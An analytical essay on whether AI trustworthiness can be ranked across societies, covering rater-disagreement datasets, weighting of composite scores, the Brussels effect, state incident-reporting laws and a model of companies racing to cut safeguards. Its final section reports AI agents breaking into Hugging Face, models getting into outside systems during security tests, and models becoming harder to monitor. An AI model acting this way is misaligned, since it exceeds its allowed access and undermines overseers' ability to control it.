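The argument starts from Ferrario's claim that correct functioning depends on the norms of the society or organisation that builds and uses a system. If trustworthiness means functioning correctly, anyone who ranks two systems from different societies needs a standard of correctness. They could use one society's standard, but then they would mark the other system down for failing to meet a standard it wasn't built to meet. They could instead look for a standard that belongs to neither society, but pluralists doubt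 that one exists.

Ferrario gives the example of a company that sells a chatbot for answering general knowledge questions. It works well in one country, and the chief executive decides to launch it in a second, more politically sensitive one. The law there restricts language and requires the company to censor some political and historical topics. Engineers retrain the model on regional data, add filters and write a new "user safety" contract. The chief executive and the lawyers call the result another version of the same product. The engineers think the company now has two systems, and Ferrario cautiously agrees.

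The two versions are also hard to rank. When a tester asks both about an event that the second country's law forbids discussing, the first version answers, which fulfills its contract to give relevant answers, and the second refuses, which fulfills its contract to obey the law. A tester who awards a point for either response has adopted the norms of that version's country.

The argument leaves unclear how large a "society" is. Ferrario's social systems include companies and research groups as well as states, and requirements vary considerably within each. For instance, doctors in intensive care may need detailed explanations of a prediction, while hardly anyone needs them from a spam filter. Different norms alone don't make comparison impossible. Two hospitals on the same street can compare their triage systems because their norms mostly overlap. So the pluralist conclusion depends on how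 much the norms of different societies overlap.

### Whose ethics the international standards contain

Many international documents on AI ethics rely on human rights, the obvious candidate for a neutral standard, but *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) describes how contested that foundation is. At a United Nations conference in Vienna in 1993, Singapore's delegation criticised the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as ethnocentric and asked for a more globally representative account. Earlier that year, Asian governments had issued a joint declaration that accepted human rights as universal but asked that they be interpreted in light of each region's history, culture and religion.

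Advocates of these "Asian values" stressed the community over the individual, and economic and social rights over civil and political ones. They also stressed deference to elders and duties attached to social roles. A hospital that took deference to elders seriously might regard a triage system that maximises years of life as faulty, however accurately it did so.

Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, gives relationships precedence over the individual, which could change what a privacy contract requires. Suppose a company trains a model on DNA from people who have all consented. This satisfies a contract that requires individual consent, but the data also reveal a lot about the donors' relatives, whom nobody asked. Lewis and colleagues list the effect on relatives among the impacts that a standard on data sharing could cover.

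The engineers' association IEEE admits in its 2019 guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*, that its principles may lean towards Western ethics because of its membership and its use of English in deliberations. The guidelines mention Buddhism, Ubuntu and Shinto as other possible foundations but, according to Lewis and colleagues, do not cover what to do when these traditions disagree.

Lewis and colleagues also sorted the demands in three documents (the IEEE guidelines, the EU expert group's guidelines and the OECD's recommendation on AI) under the headings of ISO 26000, a general standard on social responsibility. They matched demands to human rights issues 86 times, to community involvement 21 times and to labour practices only 10 times. Some demands counted under more than one issue.

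These counts fit the charge that the documents favour individuals over groups, but they don't show that the bias is simply Western. The EU guidelines draw on the EU's own catalogue of fundamental rights but omit the right to solidarity, which covers collective action at work, and so depart from a European tradition. Lewis and colleagues work in Dublin and report the Asian, African and indigenous positions second-hand, so their paper is better evidence of what international standards omit than of what standards based on those traditions would include instead.

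### How differently people judge the same output

If norms differ between societies, their members should judge the same AI output differently. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides data that can test this. In it, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with the three to five that most such projects collect.

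Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed this collection together with seven others. They assigned each rater's country to a cultural zone, using a map based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The map has two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and participation. The researchers then modelled each rating roughly as

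rating = average + rater's strictness + item's harmfulness + group effects + noise

where the group effects could include age, gender, ethnicity and cultural zone. In six of the eight collections, adding the cultural zone significantly improved the model even after it had taken account of the demographic data available.

The improvement was small. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained differences in strictness between raters by an average of 4.64% across all eight collections. The largest reduction was 18.5%, in a collection about AI-generated images and stereotypes. Most of the variation was between people from the same zone.

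Still, this figure measures only whether one zone is stricter than another overall. Suppose raters in two zones each call 30% of the items unsafe, but one group objects to insults to religion and the other to insults to women. The two groups would be equally strict on average but disagree about most of the items that either called unsafe.

Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items. They divided the map into four quadrants and searched for items that exactly one quadrant would judge unsafe. For each quadrant *q* they estimated *H*, the probability that most people there would call the item unsafe, given the votes. The item's score for that quadrant is

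*S* = *H*(*q*) × the product of (1 − *H*) over the other quadrants

and an item with a score above 0.5 counts as culturally sensitive. One comment, for example, called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. None of eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. On those votes alone, *S* is about 0.98.

In four of the collections, including the American and Indian one, between 11% and 14% of items were culturally sensitive. In a fifth collection, about the severity of harmful topics, 3% were. A developer who hired raters from the wrong quadrants would have labelled these items safe. In the American and Indian collection, 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations were judged unsafe only by the more traditional group, presumably the Indian raters.

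The 0.5 threshold is easy to reach, however. A quadrant needs only three raters to count, and if two of three raters in one quadrant vote "unsafe" and none of three in another do, the item scores 0.64. If both groups of three came from a single population in which 40% of people found the item unsafe, the rule would still flag it about one time in five by chance. Most items had far more raters (the four collections averaged 26 to 52 per item), so chance probably explains only part of the result. With a threshold of 0.7, the overall share of sensitive items falls to about 3%. The method also misses some real disagreement, because it doesn't flag items on which two quadrants disagree with the other two.

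*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) has the widest geographical spread. It asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language social media comments for offensiveness. Even people from the same region agreed little. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and the others. The researchers chose many of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, which lowers all these figures but does not explain why the figures within and between regions are so close.

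The regional splits that did appear often didn't follow the usual line between the West and everywhere else. For example, most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural regions did not. The researchers also grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about values. Regions were generally more distinct than these moral groups, but one moral group was more cohesive than any region.

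These studies support the pluralist's premise that norms differ between societies, at least for offensive or unsafe language. They don't support the idea that each country has a single standard, because norms differ about as much among people within a country. Setting a national standard therefore means choosing which residents' norms to enforce. The evidence also can't establish which norms a system ought to follow. Davani and colleagues warn that moderation policies shouldn't necessarily differ for a group just because its members are more likely to call content offensive.

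### Combining several requirements into one level

Two societies can agree on every measurement and still rank systems differently, because a single trustworthiness level combines several measurements and someone has to decide how to weigh them. Ferrario suggests that decision trees could learn the boundaries between levels from data, and wants providers to describe the data they used. If one country's experts labelled that data, the learned boundaries would reproduce that country's trade-offs.

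*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines 12 measures in four groups and presents a composite score for AI agents, tested on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Group | What it measures | Part in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same | One third |
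| Robustness | How much performance survives faulty tools, changed data formats and rephrased instructions | One third |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success | One third |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | None |

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, so an agent that does the worst possible damage in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80 and safety counted equally with them, its overall score would be 0.8475, while an otherwise identical agent that never broke a rule would score 0.85. A reader couldn't tell from those figures that one of the agents occasionally does something as harmful as deleting a customer's database. They therefore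 treat safety as a separate, hard constraint that good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

Even within a group, the right formula depends on the job. Following similar steps each time helps an auditor but may be undesirable in creative work, and Rabanser and colleagues let users drop that measure. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 for consistent results, 0.5 for consistent steps and 0.7 for consistent costs, and another scores 0.75 on all three. The second has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.70. Without the measure of steps, the first is ahead by 0.80 to 0.75, so a bank and an advertising agency in the same city could reasonably disagree about which agent is more consistent.

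Rabanser and colleagues call their choices of measures and formulas subjective. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to reduce this subjectivity with PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. They turn ethical requirements and their components into a network, and the algorithm calculates how trust spreads through it. This removes the need to choose a weight for fairness, but somebody still has to decide what the network includes and how its parts are linked. Readers may also find a network harder to dispute than a list of weights.

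### When the ranking reverses

Suppose triage system *x* scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.70 for robustness, and system *y* scores 0.85 for both. Five reasonable ways of combining the scores do not all rank the same system first.

| Rule | *x* | *y* | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy counts 0.7, robustness 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.85 | *x* |
| Accuracy counts 0.3, robustness 0.7 | 0.775 | 0.85 | *y* |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.70 | 0.85 | *y* |
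| High if accuracy is at least 0.90 and robustness at least 0.65, medium if both are at least 0.65 | High | Medium | *x* |
| High if both are at least 0.80, medium if both are at least 0.65 | Medium | High | *y* |

A hospital with steady patient numbers and reliable equipment might sensibly give most weight to accuracy, while one that faces frequent outbreaks and power cuts might just as sensibly give most weight to robustness. This difference may have nothing to do with culture.

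But the two hospitals don't need identical weights to agree. If *w* is the weight on accuracy, *x* scores 0.70 + 0.25*w* and *y* scores 0.85 at any weight, so the ranking changes only at *w* = 0.6. A hospital with a weight of 0.3 and another with 0.5 will both prefer *y*. If that turning point were published, foreign buyers would learn more from it than from any single composite score, because they could see which side of it their own weight was on.

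Some rankings survive any change of weights. Suppose a third system, *z*, scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.72 for robustness. It matches *x* on the first measure and beats it on the second, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. In general, the gap between the weighted averages of two systems *a* and *b* is

*w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + …

If none of the differences is negative, at least one is positive and every weight is positive, the sum is positive. But if each system is better on some measure, a buyer can put either first by giving nearly all the weight to a measure on which that system is better. Bands can turn such a lead into a tie, as they do for *x* and *z* under both band rules in the table, but they cannot reverse it unless they penalise a better score.

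When a profile has many measures, one system rarely beats another on all of them. If each of 12 measures were an independent coin toss, one of two agents would win on all 12 in only 1 of every 2,048 pairs on average. Real measures tend to move together, which makes this more likely, but they don't always do so. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent.

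Requiring every weight to be positive also assumes that everyone agrees which direction is better on each measure. That is true of the number of urgent patients a triage system misses, which nobody wants to increase. But an answer about Taiwan that satisfies China's national standard can lose a point on an American test. No weighting can settle a disagreement about whether a measure should count for or against a system.

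### The objection from lax standards

If every society sets its own standard, a careless society could apparently make its systems trustworthy by setting a low one. A government or a company might announce that triage systems need to catch only 60% of urgent patients. A system that left 40 of every 100 urgent patients waiting would then meet its contract, and would seem as trustworthy locally as a system elsewhere that meets a 95% contract.

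Pluralists can reply that a system can meet its contract even if the contract is inadequate. The 60% system does what its supplier promised, and a buyer may rely on it to do that, but the promise may still be a bad one. In ordinary usage, too, a builder who promises a flimsy shed and delivers one has kept their word, even though the shed is poor.

The reply is correct, but it raises the question of who decides what is adequate. If the society that wrote the contract decides, its government can declare a lax contract adequate, and the objection still applies. If outsiders decide, they need a standard that applies across societies, which pluralists said they lacked.

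The system's function sets one limit. A system that gives every patient low priority is not doing triage at all, and no decree can change that. But this is a very low bar, because a system only slightly better than chance still sorts patients.

Another option is to ask the people who bear the consequences. If patients in the lax country would reject the 60% contract, critics can appeal to norms within that society instead of importing their own. Lewis and colleagues recommend spelling out who trusts whom, and about what, which at least prevents a government's view from being mistaken for its patients' view. But it can be hard to find out what people think, as their discussion of China's social credit system shows. Critics see a threat to individual freedom, while the government stresses the benefits to society and media reports describe public support. Lewis and colleagues cannot tell whether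 that support reflects communitarian values or reluctance to criticise the government. Patients may also expect little because they have never had better care.

Dominance is more useful to the pluralist here. Suppose the lax contract allows more missed patients than the strict one and is no better in any other respect. Any society that cares at all about missed patients has reason to prefer the strict contract, so outsiders can call the lax one worse without imposing foreign values. Pluralists can accept this because they deny only that a neutral scale ranks everything.

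But a lax contract usually has some benefit. The 60% system may run on an old phone in a clinic with no doctor, where the alternative is no triage. Whether it is good enough depends on money, staff and what else the clinic could do, and people who work there may judge that better than a committee in Geneva. A government that could easily afford a better system but would rather not pay for it can make the same argument. To tell the two cases apart, critics have to look at budgets and alternatives, which a trustworthiness profile doesn't contain.

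### A shared minimum with local additions

Another reply to the objection is to agree on a minimum that every society must meet, and let each add its own requirements. The Asian governments of 1993 asked for something like this when they accepted universal rights but wanted room to interpret them. An ISO working group on the ethics of AI took a similar approach. It had to avoid adopting any particular set of values, so it considered building on ISO 26000, which ISO had already accepted. That standard covers 37 issues and includes community involvement among an organisation's responsibilities. Lewis and colleagues think this could let local people shape how a multinational behaves where they live.

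Some evidence suggests that governments, companies and other organisations agree on enough to start. Papademas and colleagues compared ten reviews of AI ethics guidelines, each covering between 6 and 200 documents. The reviews mostly converged on the same few principles, including transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. All seven of the EU expert group's requirements had a counterpart among the most frequent principles. However, the ten reviews presumably share many documents, so their findings are not independent. If those documents lean towards Western ethics, as the IEEE suspects its own does, counting them cannot correct the bias.

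The larger weakness is that the agreement concerns principles, and a minimum stated as a principle rules out very little. A government with a 60% triage contract can sincerely endorse safety. To rule that contract out, the minimum needs a measure and a threshold, and governments have found it much harder to agree on those. Political support for enforcing a minimum may also be weak. In 2019 the G20 countries, including China and Russia, adopted principles for trustworthy AI based on the OECD's, but only "noted" the section on international cooperation.

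Local additions can also conflict with the minimum. Suppose the minimum requires chatbots not to state falsehoods, and the second country in Ferrario's example forbids discussion of certain historical events. A chatbot can satisfy both rules by openly refusing to discuss those events. If the minimum instead requires truthful answers to factual questions, no chatbot can satisfy both. China's standard limits refusals as well as forbidden content, so open refusal only partly resolves the conflict there.

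A numerical minimum does not end the disagreement about weights either. If the shared minimum for robustness were 0.75, system *x* would fail everywhere, and a hospital that cared mostly about accuracy would lose the system it preferred. At 0.70, *x* would barely pass, and each hospital could apply its own weights. Countries that value robustness therefore have reason to push for the higher minimum, and countries already using *x* have reason to oppose it.

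## What developers do when standards differ

Companies have to decide what to build before governments agree on a shared minimum standard. Suppose a firm sells triage software in Germany, Texas and Singapore. It can build one product to the strictest of the three sets of rules, sell a different version in each place, or avoid the market where compliance costs the most. If a competitor sells a similar product with fewer precautions, the firm may also be tempted to drop some of its own.

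| Response | When it makes sense | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything to the strictest standard | A second version would cost more than giving every customer the compliant one | Strong in other industries, indirect for AI |
| Make regional versions | The change is cheap, or the rules conflict | Documented |
| Stay out of a market, or enter late | Compliance costs or legal doubts outweigh the expected sales | Documented, mostly as delays |
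| Lower safeguards to match rivals | Coming first is worth a lot and the rivals are close | Mostly predicted, though companies have reserved the right to do it |

### Why companies follow EU rules outside the EU

Companies often apply EU rules to customers who live elsewhere, although no law makes them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out when one jurisdiction's rules can spread in this way:

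- Its market is too large for foreign companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules protect people who can't easily leave, such as consumers. Investors can move their money to escape a rule, so financial rules spread less easily.
- Companies can't make separate versions for different markets, or wouldn't gain by it.

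When all these conditions hold, the stricter regulator prevails even if an equally large power disagrees. Exporters that have paid to meet EU rules may then lobby their own governments to adopt them, so that domestic competitors have to pay too. Bradford calls the change in company behaviour a *de facto* Brussels effect and the change in foreign law a *de jure* one.

Some companies keep a single standard even when they could make different versions of their products for different markets. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford says they may want a uniform global brand or want customers to associate them with high standards.

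Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the proposed AI Act. They tentatively predicted that companies would offer some EU-compliant AI products worldwide, particularly medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets tend to be regional.

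Their argument about cost comes down to a comparison. Suppose a company already has a version that complies with EU law and has *N* customers outside the EU. Let *v* be the yearly cost of compliance for each extra customer, *L* the profit it would lose because some of those customers dislike the compliant version, and *F* the yearly cost of maintaining a second version. A single version is cheaper if

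*vN* + *L* < *F*

If *v* is €2, *L* is zero and *F* is €6 million, the company should keep one version as long as it has fewer than 3 million customers outside the EU. Above that number, it saves money by splitting the product. The Brussels effect is therefore weaker when the foreign market is large and stronger when the European market is large.

The AI Act's requirements differ in how they affect *v*. Once a supplier has tested a model for robustness, selling it to another hospital adds little to the cost of testing. Human oversight, however, may need more staff for every new customer. Siegmann and Anderljung compare it with content moderation, which occupied between 15,000 and 35,000 people at Facebook, according to a 2021 estimate. A triage supplier might therefore sell the same tested model everywhere but provide trained supervisors only in Europe.

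*F* depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early or late "forking". Adding a notice that tells users they are talking to a chatbot is a late fork, because developers only have to change the interface. A requirement for more representative training data may force an early fork, because developers may have to retrain the model. Early forks are expensive, which gives developers a reason to build a single version.

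However, the Act also requires training data to reflect the place where people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose demands. A triage model for an ageing German region may need different data from one for a young city in Texas. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies would have less reason to sell the same model elsewhere if authorities read this provision strictly enough to require training only on European data.

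### The forecast after the delay

The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 and August 2028, so no company has yet had to make this choice under binding rules. The best available figures come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies' public disclosures. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the firms citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU, and that the study describes this as evidence of a Brussels effect.

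Only 13% of the companies have any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, refer to the Act. The 47% of these that are based outside the EU amount to roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of the 96 (35%) are American.

Knowing where a company is headquartered also does little to explain why it cites the Act. An American firm that sells hiring software in France will have to comply with the Act for that software. Its compliance would be evidence of a Brussels effect only if it gave customers in Ohio the same protections, and the study's citation counts don't measure that. The practices behind the citations look limited too, since only 12.4% of companies worldwide have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

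Commentators disagree about how much the delay has weakened the EU's influence. The research institute PISM argues that the EU acted under pressure from the United States and American technology companies, and that the amendments weaken its position as a global standard-setter. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* describes a "Washington Pull" towards more permissive rules. When the Commission first proposed the delay, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that it did not go far enough and tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further changes in digital law. By contrast, Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time.

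Bradford's conditions help to sort out this dispute. The delay has not made the European market smaller or second versions cheaper. It has made the rules less strict for now, and it may have made companies doubt that the EU will enforce them. The EU has also lost some of the advantage of going first, which Siegmann and Anderljung counted in favour of their forecast. Adopting European rules everywhere also has a new drawback, because American agencies may now ask vendors to disclose changes they made to comply with foreign regulations.

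Other parts of the Act went ahead. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). New rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect the same day, and more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to follow them. The labels will be a simple early test of the forecast. They are a late fork, so a company could easily remove them outside Europe, but Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that it would keep them because removing them might look dishonest.

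### Fifteen days or 72 hours

The "strictest standard" is easiest to identify when rules differ only in a number, as two American state laws nearly do. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The law firm comment *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this and some other provisions a marked departure from California's law.

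The two periods also start at different points. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If a developer reaches that point at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, and counts that as the day of discovery under California law, its New York report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and its California report on 16 March. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

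The developer could send both reports on Thursday. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, so nearly the same text would work for both. A developer that wanted more time to investigate could wait until 16 March to tell California, but it would gain little privacy, because New York's office may share reports with other government bodies. California also accepts amended reports, which removes the main reason to wait. So developers will probably treat the 72-hour limit as the deadline in both states, although nobody can check this until the New York law applies.

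New York's legislators had already moved closer to California. They amended their law to use the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, California's cap. The two states' deadlines still differ in law, but companies will probably follow the stricter one.

Both laws also allow the state offices to designate federal reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to their own, or stricter. A developer that declares its intention to follow those rules then counts as complying with the state's. In California, a developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law. Deciding whether a deadline is equivalent is fairly simple, but deciding whether two fairness tests are equivalent would be much harder.

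### Regional versions

Companies have good reason to make regional versions of a product when doing so is cheap. After the rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung give this as an example of a late fork, and note that many global companies already sell different products in China.

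Sometimes a single version of a system cannot comply with every country's rules because they conflict, as they can over what a chatbot may say about history. A worldwide version built to the strictest speech law would extend that country's censorship to everyone else, and the Oversight Board's tests of American models found some behaviour of this kind. Regional versions may therefore be better for speech, where the strictest rule is not necessarily the safest.

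*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that some American firms responded to the EU's digital laws by redesigning only their European services. It names no companies, so Tesla is still the clearer example.

Evidence about one regional version of a system may not apply to another. American accident figures for Autopilot come from a system that does more of the driving than the European version. Only European data can show whether those figures overstate the danger in Europe, because the car attempts less there, or understate it, because drivers have to take over more often.

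The answer depends on the change. In Ferrario's example, a company alters a chatbot for a country that censors some topics. The new "user safety" contract alone makes the altered version a different system under Ferrario's criterion, but much of the evidence may still be useful.

Suppose first that the engineers only add a filter, and that it blocks 4% of questions. The original assistant answers 90% of all questions correctly. With the filter, 96 of every 100 questions get through, and the assistant answers between 86 and 90 of them correctly, depending on how many of the blocked questions it would have answered correctly. If people in both countries ask the same mix of questions, the company can calculate without another test that the assistant's accuracy on the questions it still answers is between 89.6% and 93.8%.

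In Ferrario's example, the engineers also retrain the model on regional data. Retraining can change the answer to any question, so this guarantee no longer holds and the company has to run its tests again. But if the two versions give the same answer in substance to 1,870 of 2,000 test questions, reviewers only have to judge the other 130, plus any questions where local law or custom changes what counts as correct.

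The earlier a company splits a system into two versions, the more the split costs and the harder the versions are to compare. After a late split, most of the evidence is still usable, but after an early one the company has to produce much of it twice. Siegmann and Anderljung list these extra verification costs among the reasons to keep one version. They suggest that countries that trade heavily with the EU could reduce these costs by accepting products with the EU's CE safety mark without further approval.

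### Staying out, or arriving late

Leaving a large market is expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung cite investors' estimates that an average AI company keeps 50 to 60% of its revenue as profit. A company with a 50% margin spends 50 cents of every euro it earns. If compliance raised its costs by 10%, it would spend 55 cents and still keep 45 by staying in the market. A small firm may do better to stay out, for example if compliance costs a fixed €400,000 a year and European customers would bring in only €300,000 of profit.

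Siegmann and Anderljung accordingly expected companies to delay European releases, or to start elsewhere, more than to abandon Europe. The best-known cases mostly fit this:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, while it dealt with questions from the Irish data protection authority.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring, about five months after their American release.
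- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 3.2 that September withheld those models from people living in the EU and companies based there.

None of these companies blamed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The disputes were about personal data and competition, so they show that legal uncertainty can delay a product, but not that trustworthiness requirements do. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators for a delay because it puts pressure on the regulators, and the product may be late for other reasons.

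Meta's licence still let people in the EU use products that others had built with the withheld models. A hospital in Munich could not build its own triage assistant on one of these models, but it could buy such an assistant from a firm in Boston. The hospital would then depend on a model that Meta had chosen not to offer directly in the EU.

A company can also stay in the EU market but refuse the EU's preferred way of complying. The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

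Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still show by other means that its models comply with the Act. This makes comparison harder, because signatories describe their risk assessments under the same headings, while a company outside the code can choose its own. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so comparing its safety documents with OpenAI's is easier than comparing the two companies' copyright policies.

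### A model of the race to cut corners

The worry about the fourth response is that competition will weaken safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its system causes no disaster.

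A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds safely, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake a leader that chooses safety *s* only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*.

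| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race between teams is more dangerous when it is closer or more hostile. They also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that it grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

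Suppose we extend the third row of the table with a law that requires both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.6. The follower can no longer overtake by dropping below 0.6, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.8 without losing the lead, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20%. If the law binds only the leader, a follower in a country without the law wins by choosing just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster is about 60%. That is still lower than with no law, but the company from the stricter country loses the race, which gives it a reason to lobby against the law.

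The model has a single winner and leaves out liability for accidents and customers who might refuse an unsafe product. Bradford reviews research that casts doubt on races to the bottom in general. Some of it found, for example, that businesses did not move in large numbers to countries with weak pollution laws. But a factory that stays put loses only a little profit each year, while a team in the model loses everything if it comes second. How far the model applies to AI depends on whether coming first is worth that much, although companies that believe it is will behave as the model predicts even if they are wrong.

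### Clauses about rivals' safeguards

Some company frameworks have explicitly allowed the company to respond to rivals. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

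OpenAI's April 2025 framework set more conditions. The company could adjust its requirements if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

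There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that blocks the same help protects few people and may lose customers to the less careful product. But this argument works only if the two models are comparable, and the company has to establish that without seeing its competitor's files. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test is easier to apply because a company normally uses it to compare two of its own models.

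The first difficulty is comparing capability when companies measure it against different baselines. Suppose company A measures how many steps of a laboratory protocol novices complete correctly. They manage 30% with the tools of 2021 and 55% with A's model, a gain of 25 percentage points. Company B reports that its own model raises success by only 5 points over current tools. B's model could be much less dangerous than A's, but if novices already manage 48% with current tools, it takes them to 53%, almost the same as A's. A cannot tell which is the case without B's baseline figure.

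Safeguards are even harder to compare. One company may rely on filters that block dangerous answers, and another on checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts. Outsiders can test the filters by sending malicious requests, as US government testers did with DeepSeek's models, but they can't easily measure how many dangerous customers the second company turned away.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should prevent a downward spiral, but only if companies measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 80 on some scale, each underestimates the other's by 10, and each has a clause allowing it to drop to one point above its rival. The first estimates its rival at 70 and drops to 71. The second then estimates the first at 61 and drops to 62. The first now estimates the second at 52 and drops to 53, with each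 company believing throughout that it is the more careful one.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced using its clause by the end of 2025. The closest thing to a documented case came in February 2026, when Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic therefore weakened a promise because of its rivals, as one would expect from the race model. The policy change does not by itself show that any released model had weaker safeguards.

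### One incident, several regulators

In 2026, one set of incidents came before several regulators at once. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into outside systems during security tests. According to Uuk, the European Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies.

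| Regime | What it is concerned with | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large-scale risks from general-purpose models | The Commission requested information |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | The agency issued subpoenas |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" as the law defines them | In force, with a high bar for reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with a 72-hour deadline | Not yet in force |

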